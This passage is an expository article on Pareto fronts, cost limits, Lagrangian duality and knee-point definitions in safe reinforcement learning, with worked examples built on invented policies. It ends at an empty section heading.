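# Pareto fronts and knee points in the evaluation of safe reinforcement learning

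## Safe reinforcement learning and the trade-off between reward and cost

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains systems to do a task well while keeping accidents, damage or other unwanted events below a stated level. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot controller or a program that steers a car) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which records unsafe events. Earning more reward often means incurring more cost, since a robot that hurries towards its goal tends to hit more things. Researchers therefore train many versions of an agent, plot each one by its reward and cost, and keep the versions that no other version beats on both. These form the Pareto front, and the point where the front bends most sharply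 is its knee point. Researchers use fronts to compare training methods. Whether the knee point is also a good version to deploy, as it can seem to be, depends on how the safety requirement is formulated.

### Policies, costs and limits

A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each available action in each state of the environment. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over episodes, and its cost is the total of the separate penalty signal, averaged in the same way.

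*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a robot receives reward for moving towards a target area and for reaching it. By default, the cost is 1 on every time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random between episodes, so the same policy produces different reward and cost totals each time, and these have to be averaged. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which reuses Safety Gym's robots, also includes tasks in which simulated walkers receive more reward for moving faster but have to respect a speed constraint.

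The cost limit is the highest average cost that the problem allows. Putting return, cost and limit together gives the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal model of the field. A Markov decision process specifies the states of an environment, the available actions, the reward, and the probabilities of moving from state to state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds m cost functions, each with its own limit d_i. With J_R(π) for the return of a policy π and J_Ci(π) for its i-th cost, the problem is:

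maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, m.

A policy that meets all m inequalities is feasible, and a solution is a feasible policy with the highest return. Some researchers discount later rewards and costs, multiplying them by ever smaller factors before summing them. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted totals over episodes of 1,000 steps, and return and cost are also undiscounted totals in the examples below.

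A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe events from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The fine corresponds to the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight a training method puts on cost when it combines return and cost into one objective. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can tell before training which penalty would produce a desired level of safety, whereas a limit specifies that level directly.

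A limit on average cost is a fairly weak constraint, though. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, while another has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25, and a plot of return against average cost puts them at the same position on the cost axis. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint and counts the limit on expected total cost among the most popular. One of the stricter formulations requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1, which the second policy would fail.

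The first Safety Gym experiments give a rough empirical estimate of the trade-off between reward and cost. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 1.0 when it ignored cost. On that scale, a version of PPO that adapts its penalty to a cost limit earned a return of only 0.24, and its average excess over the limit fell to 0.026. On the tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, the constrained version had a normalised return of 0.0, and the researchers report that constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. Some of the lost return therefore reflects poor training rather than a necessary trade-off, and a better algorithm might recover it without any extra cost.

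### Dominance, the front and the knee

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on return and on every cost, and better on at least one of them. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the front this way, while *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the term for the values that these policies achieve. Both usages give the same points on a plot.

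Six invented policies, with one cost and a cost limit of 25, make the definitions concrete:

| Policy | Cost | Return | Feasible at a limit of 25? | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | yes | yes |
| B | 10 | 16 | yes | yes |
| C | 20 | 24 | yes | yes |
| D | 30 | 24.5 | no | yes |
| E | 40 | 26 | no | yes |
| F | 25 | 22 | yes | no |

In every plot and example from here on, cost increases to the right and return increases upward, so better policies lie higher and further left. A policy dominates any policy directly below it, directly to its right, or both below and to the right. C has a lower cost than F (20 against 25) and a higher return (24 against 22), so C dominates F. Among the other five policies, each step to the right raises both cost and return, so none dominates another and all five belong to the front. With a single cost, we can check this quickly by listing the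 policies in order of rising cost and keeping each one whose return exceeds that of every lower-cost policy. The returns in that order are 10, 16, 24, 22, 24.5 and 26, and only F's 22 does not exceed all the returns before it.

A policy can be on the Pareto front and still exceed the cost limit, as D and E do. F is within the limit, although it is not on the front. Of the four feasible policies (A, B, C and F), C has the highest return, so it is the solution to the constrained problem among these six policies.

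A Pareto front is always relative to the policies being compared. A seventh policy with cost 20 and return 25 would dominate C, D and F, and C would no longer be on the front. Nobody directly observes the front over all possible policies in a task of any size. Experimenters can only plot an empirical front, drawn from policies that have been trained and measured. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. A policy is globally Pareto-optimal if no setting of the parameters yields a policy that dominates it, and locally Pareto-optimal if no nearby setting does. They judge that most deep reinforcement learning does not meet the conditions that guarantee a local optimum is also global. An empirical front can therefore lie below the true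 one even when every training run has converged.

The knee point is where a front bends most sharply, so that moving in either direction worsens one objective a lot for a small improvement in the other. In the table, it is C. Moving from B to C adds 10 units of cost and 8 units of return, while moving from C to D adds another 10 units of cost but only half a unit of return. Calculating a knee point requires a formula and a common scale for the two axes, but here the bend is easy to see.

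Measured fronts can have bends like this. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) plots return against cost for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On one of the Circle tasks, the front climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and is much flatter beyond it. On a Button task, the slope stays roughly constant, so not every front has a pronounced knee.

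### From the cost limit to a point on the front

C is both the knee and the solution at a limit of 25. Changing the limit can change the solution, but the front and its knee stay the same. The solution is the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line drawn at the limit. It is B at a limit of 10, D at 30, and E at 40 or more. Below 5, no policy in the table is feasible.

The reason why one can always take the answer from the front is short. Among the feasible policies with the highest return, choose one with the lowest cost, and suppose that some other policy dominated it. That other policy would have a cost no higher than the chosen one, so it would also be feasible. Its return would be no lower, and since the chosen policy already has the highest feasible return, the two returns would be equal. The other policy could then dominate only by having a lower cost, which contradicts the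 choice. With several costs the argument still works if one chooses, among the tied policies, one that no other tied policy dominates. (For infinitely many policies one also has to assume that these best values exist.)

By this argument, at least one solution to the constrained problem lies on the front, but others may not. For example, a policy with cost 23 and return 24 would be feasible at a limit of 25 and would tie with C for the highest return. It would solve the constrained problem as well as C does, because the problem does not reward lowering cost further once the limit is met. C would still dominate it, with the same return at three units less cost.

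When the policies form a continuous, rising front, the highest point within the limit lies exactly on the vertical line. Spoor and colleagues describe constrained optimisation this way, as picking the point on the front that corresponds to the desired limit. With only a handful of trained policies, there may be no point on the line, and one then takes the nearest front point to its left, such as C, which has a cost of 20 under a limit of 25.

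Conversely, with one cost, every policy on the front solves the constrained problem when the limit equals that policy's own cost, because any policy with a higher return and no more cost would dominate it. Solving the problem repeatedly under different limits can therefore recover the whole front. In multi-objective optimisation, this is called the epsilon-constraint method. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues build on the same idea in Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, an algorithm that breaks the search for a front into a sequence of constrained single-objective problems. However, *C-MORL* (2024), which proposes a different way to fill in a front, states that the running time of epsilon-constraint methods grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

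### Where lower cost stops counting

The constrained problem differs from the multi-objective problem in what it assumes a user wants, as well as in having a limit on cost. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the front is the right set of candidates when all we know about a user's preferences is that more of each objective is better. Under that assumption, A's cost of 5 is an advantage over C's cost of 20, and some users will give up 14 units of return for it.

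Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, at which a system meets the requirement and reducing the cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer. They identify this point with the cost limit and note that the multi-objective formulation has no standard equivalent. If the requirement in the example really saturates at 25, then A, B and C are equally safe, and C is better than the other two because it does more of the task. C and the policy at cost 23 tie because cost no longer affects the comparison once both are within the limit.

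The limit also changes how policies that exceed it rank. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks a constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so F would rank above D and E even though only D and E are on the front. Among feasible agents that have had equal amounts of training, they apply dominance to return and to the average cost per step over the whole of training. They do not assume saturation for this second measure. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened while the agent was learning, so costs below the threshold count in full. Ray and colleagues therefore apply saturation to the requirement on the finished policy, but not to every measure of harm.

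Zhou and colleagues start from the Pareto front. A car that never moves may be Pareto-optimal because nothing is safer, and so may a record-breaking racing car that crashes. They conclude that not every Pareto-optimal policy makes sense under a constraint, and propose looking for "Pareto-feasible" policies, which are on the front and within the limit. This definition excludes the racing car but still admits the parked one, just as it admits A, B and C, and only the requirement of the highest return separates these policies.

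The strength of the saturation argument depends on where the limit came from. If a traffic standard or an engineering tolerance sets the limit, treating everything below it as equally safe is at least a considered decision. Benchmark limits have less justification. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for all their constrained experiments, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5 per cent of the steps in an episode, and describe such thresholds as values that a human selects. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 25 again for the Goal and Button tasks of Safety Gymnasium. Spoor and colleagues complain that people often choose the limit arbitrarily, without asking how restrictive it is for the task. A robot that enters hazard zones on 24 steps out of 1,000 seems less safe than one that does so on 5, even though both are below the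 limit of 25.

If the cost limit is not yet fixed, the part of the front to its left matters again, because a stricter limit may turn out to be the right one. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns a set of constraint-satisfying policies for cases where the exact constraint is not known in advance.

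## What theory says about the shape of the front

The front formed by the invented policies A to E flattens as cost rises, except between D and E. Each extra unit of cost adds 1.2 units of return between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, 0.05 between C and D, and 0.15 between D and E. D therefore lies just below the straight line from C to E, which leaves a shallow dent in the front. In theory, the true front has no dents if the agent may use any randomised policy and policies are judged only by their average return and cost. The same theory identifies the Lagrange multiplier with the slope of the front and explains why training with a fixed multiplier cannot single out a policy like D.

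### How often a policy visits each state and action

The occupancy measure of a policy π, written ρ_π(s, a), is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. If later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the definition is

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t and P is the probability under π. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the share is the expected number of visits divided by the number of steps.

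The return is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action, with the total rescaled by 1/(1 − γ) or by the number of steps. Cost is calculated the same way.

In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) characterised the occupancy measures that policies can achieve and used them to turn the constrained problem into a linear program. An occupancy measure gives the share of time the agent spends in each state and action. The shares must be non-negative, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the agent starts or arrives there. These conditions are linear in the shares, as are return, cost and the limits on cost.

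It follows that the average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, so the set is convex. An agent can achieve the average by tossing a coin before each episode to choose which policy to follow throughout, or by following a single policy that randomises at each step. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities can give the wrong single policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it presses a button on both steps of a two-step episode. One policy always presses and earns 1, while another never presses and earns 0. If we average their action probabilities, the robot presses with probability 1/2 on each step and earns 1/4 on average. The correct average weights each policy's action probabilities in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. Only the first policy reaches the state "pressed once", so the combined policy presses with probability 1/2 on the first step and,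 if it did press, always presses again, which earns 1/2 on average, the same as the coin toss.

Since return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, the achievable pairs of cost and return also form a convex set. Let V(d) be the best return at cost limit d. Mixing the best policies for two limits, d_1 and d_2, half and half gives a policy whose cost is at most (d_1 + d_2)/2 and whose return is the average of V(d_1) and V(d_2). The best return at the limit (d_1 + d_2)/2 is therefore at least that average. The same argument works for any other proportions, so V is concave, which means that each equal increase in the limit adds no more return than the one before. Concavity doesn't guarantee a knee, because a straight line is also concave.

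### The Lagrangian and the slope of the front

The objective that combines return and cost through the multiplier λ is called the Lagrangian. With a single cost it is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies. For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the return. Every g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on V(d), the best feasible return. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and V(d).

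Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof covers discounted problems and all randomised policies. It uses the mixing argument above to show that V is concave, then applies a general theorem that concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap. Altman had already shown that, for countable state spaces and under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the linear program and its dual.

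The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. In the button example, averaging two policies' action probabilities gave a return of 1/4, below the average of their returns. The problem is convex when we describe policies by their occupancy measures instead.

The mixing argument also assumes that the environment has one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are uncertain and a policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the uncertainty is removed. Worst-case values are not linear in a single occupancy measure, so the worst-case value of a mixture of two policies need not be the average of their worst-case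 values.

When the gap is zero, the best multiplier λ* has a geometric meaning. V(d) then equals g(λ*), which is at least L(π, λ*) for every policy π. Rearranging gives

J_R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ* (J_C(π) − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that passes through the best return at the cost limit, and no policy lies above it. Where the front is smooth, this line is its tangent, and the multiplier λ* is the extra return available per extra unit of allowed cost. At a corner, where the slope changes abruptly, λ* can take any value between the slopes on either side.

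### Which policies a multiplier can find

In the invented example, we can score each policy by its return minus λ times its cost:

| Policy | Score at λ = 1.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 11 | 15.5 |
| C | −6 | 4 | 14 | 23 |
| D | −20.5 | −5.5 | 9.5 | 23 |
| E | −34 | −14 | 6 | 24 |
| Highest | A | B | C | E |

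A has the highest score for every λ above 1.2, B from 0.8 to 1.2, C from 0.1 to 0.8, and E below 0.1, with ties at the boundaries. These boundaries are the slopes of the straight lines from A to B, B to C and C to E. D never has the highest score, because it outscores C only when λ is below 0.05 and E only when λ is above 0.15. F is missing from the table because C outscores it at every λ.

A, B, C and E are supported points, meaning that each is best for some fixed weighting of return and cost. D is an unsupported point. It is on the front and solves the constrained problem at a limit of 30, but no multiplier would make it the best choice, even for a perfect training algorithm.

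C is best over a wide range of multipliers because the front bends sharply there. But between C and E, if mixtures are allowed, every limit strictly between 20 and 40 has the same best multiplier, 0.1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) states that weights and constraint levels trace the same front, although the relationship between them is not trivial. In this example, training at a series of different multipliers would produce C many times and would probably skip everything between C and E.

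This example also has a duality gap. At a cost limit of 25, the best of the six policies is C, with a return of 24, but the lowest upper bound on the return is 24.5, at λ = 0.1, so the gap is 0.5. If the agent may mix policies, it can use C in three episodes out of four and E in the fourth. The average cost is then exactly 25 and the average return is 24.5, which equals the upper bound, so there is no gap.

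A zero gap does not mean that training ends with this mixture. Paternain and colleagues analyse an algorithm that alternates between finding the best policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. In terms of cost, the adjustment is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. Suppose that η is 0.002 and the limit is 25. Whenever λ is below 0.1, the algorithm picks E, whose cost of 40 raises λ by 0.03. Whenever λ is above 0.1, it picks C, whose cost of 20 lowers λ by 0.01. In the long run, it picks C about three times as often as E, so the average over all rounds approaches the mixture. The policy in any single round is still C or E, and if training happens to stop on E, the final policy exceeds the limit by 15. For this reason, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* seems too optimistic where that paper (2021) describes finding the multipliers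 as the only, and relatively simple, extra task in constrained reinforcement learning. At λ = 0.1, C, E and every mixture of them have the same score, so the right multiplier does not identify the right policy.

### Replacing a policy with a coin toss

Choosing C or E by a fair coin before each episode gives an average cost of 30 and an average return of 25. D has the same cost but a return of 24.5, so the coin toss dominates it. *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, a doctoral dissertation (Röpke, 2026), gives a similar example with traffic lights. The first setting has a delay of 10 minutes per vehicle and a safety score of 9, the second 8 minutes and 7, and the third 9 minutes and 7.5. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but an equal mixture of them does, with a delay of 9 minutes and a score of 8.

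A user may still have good reasons to prefer D. The coin toss meets a limit of 30 only on average, and half of all episodes run under E, whose average cost is 40. Röpke distinguishes between users who judge a policy by its average outcome and users who judge each outcome first and then average their judgements. The difference matters when harm is not proportional to cost. Suppose that each policy's cost does not vary between episodes, and that a robot needs repairs after any episode with a cost above 30. If a repair is as bad as losing 5 units of return, C is worth 24, D is worth 24.5, and E is worth 26 − 5 = 21. The coin toss is worth 22.5, the average of C and E. D is therefore the best policy of all for this user, even though the coin toss dominates it on the plot.

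A single policy that randomises at each step could match the coin toss's averages without committing a whole episode to E. It might spread the cost more evenly over episodes, but the occupancy measure does not guarantee this because it gives only average frequencies.

Röpke notes that deterministic policies are preferable where people need to interpret a decision or rely on its safety, as in medical treatment protocols. However, these policies can be harder to compute. For a known environment with finitely many states and actions, one can compute the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

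Memory can sometimes replace randomness. In one of Röpke's examples, an agent earns 3 units of one reward for collecting a package or 3 units of another for delivering one, and both actions return it to the same state. A deterministic policy without memory must repeat the same action forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 30 units of one reward and none of the other. A policy that remembers its last action can alternate, earning about 15.8 units for collecting and 14.2 for delivering.

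### Unsupported points in restricted classes of policies

A class of neural-network policies rarely includes every randomised policy. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common choice is a Gaussian policy. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and sometimes its width, and the agent draws its action from that curve. Mixing two Gaussian policies with distant centres gives a distribution with two peaks, which no single Gaussian can match. The class of Gaussian policies is not closed under mixing, so the proof that the front is concave does not apply to it.

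The Schaffer function and the Fonseca-Fleming function, two standard test functions from multi-objective optimisation, show when this matters. Each has two objectives to minimise, and linear weighting looks for the action that minimises their weighted sum.

In its usual form, the Schaffer function has two objectives to minimize, x² and (x − 2)², where x is the action. If the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, the best action is x = 2(1 − w), so raising w from 0 to 1 moves the solution smoothly from 2 to 0 and reaches every optimal compromise. Randomizing between actions does not help here, because choosing 0 or 2 with equal probability gives an average of 2 on both objectives, while x = 1 gives 1 on both.

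With one action variable, the Fonseca-Fleming objectives are 1 − exp(−(x − 1)²) and 1 − exp(−(x + 1)²), again to be minimised. The compromise x = 0 scores about 0.63 on both. A coin toss between x = 1 and x = −1 averages about 0.49 on both, so it dominates the compromise. A Gaussian policy centred at 0 can lower both scores by spreading its actions out, but only to about 0.57. With equal weights, x = 1 and x = −1 each average about 0.49 over the two objectives, which is better than even the best such Gaussian. Linear weighting therefore ends up at or very near one of these extremes.

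The convexity result still holds for the full set of policies. If the agent could use every distribution over actions, it could use the coin toss, and the front would be at least as good as the straight line between the extremes. Gaussian policies cannot represent the coin toss, and the compromises they can represent are unsupported.

Röpke reports a similar effect with deterministic policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, a simulated submarine looks for treasure while trying to save fuel, and some of the best compromises lie in dents of the front. Two algorithms designed for supported points missed some of these compromises. Their error, the shift needed for their fronts to cover every missed point, averaged 5.2 units for one algorithm and 28.6 for the other over five random seeds, although the second figure varied widely between seeds. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which searches one region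 of the front at a time, had an error of zero with two of the three learning algorithms Röpke paired with it. In Minecart, a task whose designers intended a front without dents, the two algorithms for supported points had the smallest errors.

How much a restricted class can lose depends on how well it approximates the missing policies. Paternain and colleagues consider classes that can match the action probabilities of any policy, in every state, to within a total difference of ε. For one cost, the parametrised dual problem then falls short of the true optimum by at most

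(B_R + λ_ε B_C) · ε / (1 − γ),

where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost in one step and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most B_R + λ_ε B_C, about as much as a single step can contribute. For Gaussian policies the bound is of little use. The total difference between a distribution with two narrow, distant peaks and the nearest Gaussian is about 1, and the permitted loss is then at least as large as the highest possible return. The researchers themselves acknowledge that networks which output only a mean and perhaps a variance do not generally satisfy their assumption.

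Their own experiment separates the effect of a restricted policy class from that of imperfect training. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, either by a short route over an unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one. It had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When the researchers computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single step of approximate learning per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and could be expected only to come close to zero. They then forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. Coarser groups produced a larger gap, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

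### What a dent in a measured front can mean

If the environment is fixed and return and cost are averages, the front over all randomised policies cannot have a dent. If an empirical front has one, the cause is a restricted class of policies, training that failed to find a better policy, or noise in the measurements, but we cannot tell which from the dent alone.

Noise is the easiest explanation to underestimate. D lies only half a unit of return below the line from C to E, and differences between training runs could easily produce a dent of that size. If the dent persists over many runs, a sensible next test is to train further, perhaps starting from the parameters of C or E. Finding a policy on or above the line would show that the earlier runs had stopped short. If none appears, the policy class becomes a more likely explanation, although the training method may be unable to find the better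 policy. A Lagrangian method is a weak test here, even with the limit set to 30, because it still maximises a weighted sum in each round and tends to jump between C and E.

Giving the policy a random bit that stays fixed for the whole episode also enlarges the class. A network that could represent both C and E could then learn to follow C when the bit is 0 and E when it is 1. Training might not find this combined policy, but an experimenter can build it directly from the two finished policies and measure the result.

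A smooth front does not prove that training went well either, since an algorithm that loses the same amount of return at every cost also produces a front without dents. Whether to fill in a dent with a straight line depends on how people will use the front. In a comparison of average return and cost, the line from C to E shows performance that a coin toss between the two can achieve. Someone choosing a policy to deploy can use the points on that line only if the coin toss is acceptable.

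## How a knee point is defined and computed

The bend at C in the invented front is easy to see, but finding it with a program, or comparing dozens of fronts, requires a rule. *Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) describes knees only in words, as points where even a small gain on one objective brings a large loss on another. It does not specify how small, how large or on what scale. Researchers have since proposed many formulas, but Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, observe that none is widely accepted. They also criticize most current methods for returning points that merely lie somewhere in the middle of the front.

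Most work on knee points comes from engineering design and evolutionary optimisation, where researchers by convention minimise every objective. The formulas below restate the main rules for a return to maximise and a single cost to minimise.

### Distance from the line between the ends

The most common geometric definition takes the point of "maximum bulge". Let a be the policy on the front with the lowest cost and b the one with the highest return, and draw a straight line between them. The knee is the policy that lies furthest above this line. To calculate it, first scale both axes so that they run from 0 to 1 over the front:

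x(π) = (J_C(π) − J_C(a)) / (J_C(b) − J_C(a)),

y(π) = (J_R(π) − J_R(a)) / (J_R(b) − J_R(a)).

The line now runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a policy's perpendicular distance above it is (y − x)/√2. The factor √2 is the same for every policy, so the knee is the policy with the highest value of

h(π) = y(π) − x(π),

which is scaled return minus scaled cost. In the example, the ends are A (cost 5, return 10) and E (cost 40, return 26). C has used up 15 of the 35 units of cost between them and gained 14 of the 16 units of return, so h is 0.88 − 0.43 = 0.45. B has 0.23 and D has 0.19, while both ends have 0 by construction. C is the knee.

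The units of cost and return don't affect this result. If we record cost as a percentage of the 1,000 steps in an episode, every cost shrinks by a factor of ten, but so does the range we divide it by, so x stays the same. Even if we don't scale the axes, the ranking of the policies stays the same, because each policy's distance from the line is h multiplied by a number that depends only on the two ends.

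The distance rule is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum. Multiplying h by the range of returns and dropping the constants leaves J_R(π) − λ J_C(π), where λ is the range of returns divided by the range of costs, which is the slope of the line between the ends. For A to E, this slope is 16/35, or about 0.46. C had the highest weighted score for every multiplier between 0.1 and 0.8, so it is the knee. Because the rule maximizes a weighted sum, a distance knee is always a supported point, and D could never be one. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* also studies this relationship with weighted sums. It says the maximum bulge is attractive because it has good trade-offs and lies close to the unattainable "utopia point", which here would combine A's cost with E's return.

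### The Kneedle procedure

Kneedle, which Satopää, Albrecht and colleagues published in 2011 for finding knees in the behaviour of computer systems, turns the same idea into a procedure for measured curves. For a curve that rises and flattens, it works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve through the measurements to remove small wiggles.
2. Scale both axes to run from 0 to 1.
3. At each point, calculate the difference y − x.
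4. Treat every local maximum of this difference as a candidate knee.
5. Give each candidate a threshold, equal to its own difference minus S times the average horizontal spacing of the points. S is a sensitivity setting that the user chooses.
6. Move to the right from the candidate. If the difference drops below the threshold before the next local maximum, accept the candidate as a knee. Otherwise discard it.

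With only five policies, no smoothing is needed, and C's difference of 0.446 is the only local maximum. The average spacing is 0.25, so with S = 1 the threshold is 0.446 − 0.25 = 0.196. D's difference is 0.192, just below the threshold, so Kneedle accepts C as the knee. With S = 2, the threshold is below zero. No policy's difference falls that low, so Kneedle finds no knee on the same front.

The user also has to know the curve's shape and direction. In the main example for kneed, a Python implementation, the user specifies that the curve is concave and increasing, and the program places the knee at x = 0.222. Return against cost normally has this shape, but a plot of return against safety would slope down from left to right and need a different setting.

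### Angles, lost utility and trade-offs

Angle methods look at how sharply the front turns. Let s_L be the slope of the line from a policy to its left neighbour and s_R the slope of the line to its right neighbour. The reflex angle is

180° + arctan(s_L) − arctan(s_R),

and the knee is the policy with the largest one. On the scaled axes, C has an angle of 234°, B 189° and D, which lies in the dent, 168°. Giovannelli and colleagues describe a variant, the bend angle, that replaces the neighbours with the two ends of the front and so captures its overall shape. It gives C 232°, D 214° and B 213°.

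The reflex angle depends heavily on how closely the points are spaced, because any smooth curve looks almost straight between two near neighbours. In *A Knee-based Multi-objective Optimization for Gait Cycle of 25-DOF NAO Humanoid Robot*, Gupta, Pratihar and Deb (2025) tried the method on a test problem with 1,000 points on its front and had to count any angle above 180.1° as a knee. The knees stood out more clearly when they also measured angles to neighbours up to four places away and kept the largest.

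Branke and colleagues also proposed a rule based on what a user would lose if a policy were not available. Suppose the user weights scaled return by w and scaled cost by 1 − w, which gives each policy the utility

u_w(π) = w y(π) − (1 − w) x(π).

If π has the highest utility for that weight, the loss from removing it is u_w(π) minus the utility of the next best policy. Otherwise, the loss is zero. The expected marginal utility of π is this loss averaged over all weights from 0 to 1, and the knee is the policy with the highest average. C averages 0.031, ahead of A at 0.020.

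Under this rule, a good policy scores lower if the front contains a close substitute. Suppose one more training run produces a policy H with a cost of 19 and a return of 23.5. H is on the front, a little to the left of C, and a user who lost C could switch to H with almost no loss of utility. C's expected marginal utility falls from 0.031 to 0.003, and A becomes the knee, although C is as good as it was before. C is still the knee under the distance rule, and under a variant of the utility rule, described by Giovannelli and colleagues, that counts only the weights for which a policy is best. In that variant, C's share of the weights falls from 46 to 34 per cent, but is still larger than A's 28 per cent.

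A third family compares trade-offs between pairs of policies. Li, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility*, add up the scaled gains and losses from choosing one policy over another and call the first better if the gains are larger. With one cost, policy π₁ beats π₂ in this sense if

(y(π₁) − y(π₂)) − (x(π₁) − x(π₂)) > 0,

and the left-hand side is just h(π₁) − h(π₂). Comparing every pair on the front therefore gives the same knee as the distance rule. The difference is that Li and colleagues compare each policy only with others nearby, so that a front with several bends can have several knees.

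Li and colleagues tested the method against five others on 134 problem instances with two to ten objectives, measuring how far each method's knees were from the true ones. On the 54 instances with a single knee, it had the lowest error or tied for the lowest on 44 and located the knee exactly on 12. The reflex angle performed worst. On many two-objective problems, however, the new method has the same error as the distance rule, as expected from the algebra. On one of them, PMOP2, both missed the true knee by 1.2 units, while a method that lets a large gain in one objective outweigh a small loss in the other missed it by less than 0.2. Li and colleagues report that their method's advantage grows with the number of knees.

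Their review of earlier work includes a measure that is closer to the verbal definition. For each alternative to a policy, divide what the user would lose by switching to it by what the user would gain, both in scaled units, and take the smallest of these ratios. The cheapest way to leave C is to move to B, which loses 0.50 of scaled return and saves 0.29 of scaled cost, a ratio of 1.75. Leaving any other policy can cost less than it gains:

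| Policy | h | Reflex angle | Expected marginal utility | Smallest loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.23 | 189° | 0.001 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.45 | 234° | 0.031 | 1.75 |
| D | 0.19 | 168° | 0 | 0.11 |
| E | 0 | – | 0.010 | 0.22 |

The ratio is above 1 only for a policy that beats all the others on h, so it cannot change which policy is the knee. It shows how pronounced the knee is, because on a nearly straight front even the highest ratio is close to 1.

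Giovannelli and colleagues try to make the verbal definition precise for smooth fronts. They measure how fast each objective changes as the weights change, and look for the point where the largest ratio between two of these rates is smallest. With two objectives, the ratio is the slope of the front or its inverse, so they look for a slope of 1. On a concave front with scaled axes, this point is also the distance knee, because a curve is furthest from a line where the two are parallel. The method needs first and second derivatives of the objectives, or approximations to them, and a handful of trained policies does not provide these.

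### What the end points decide

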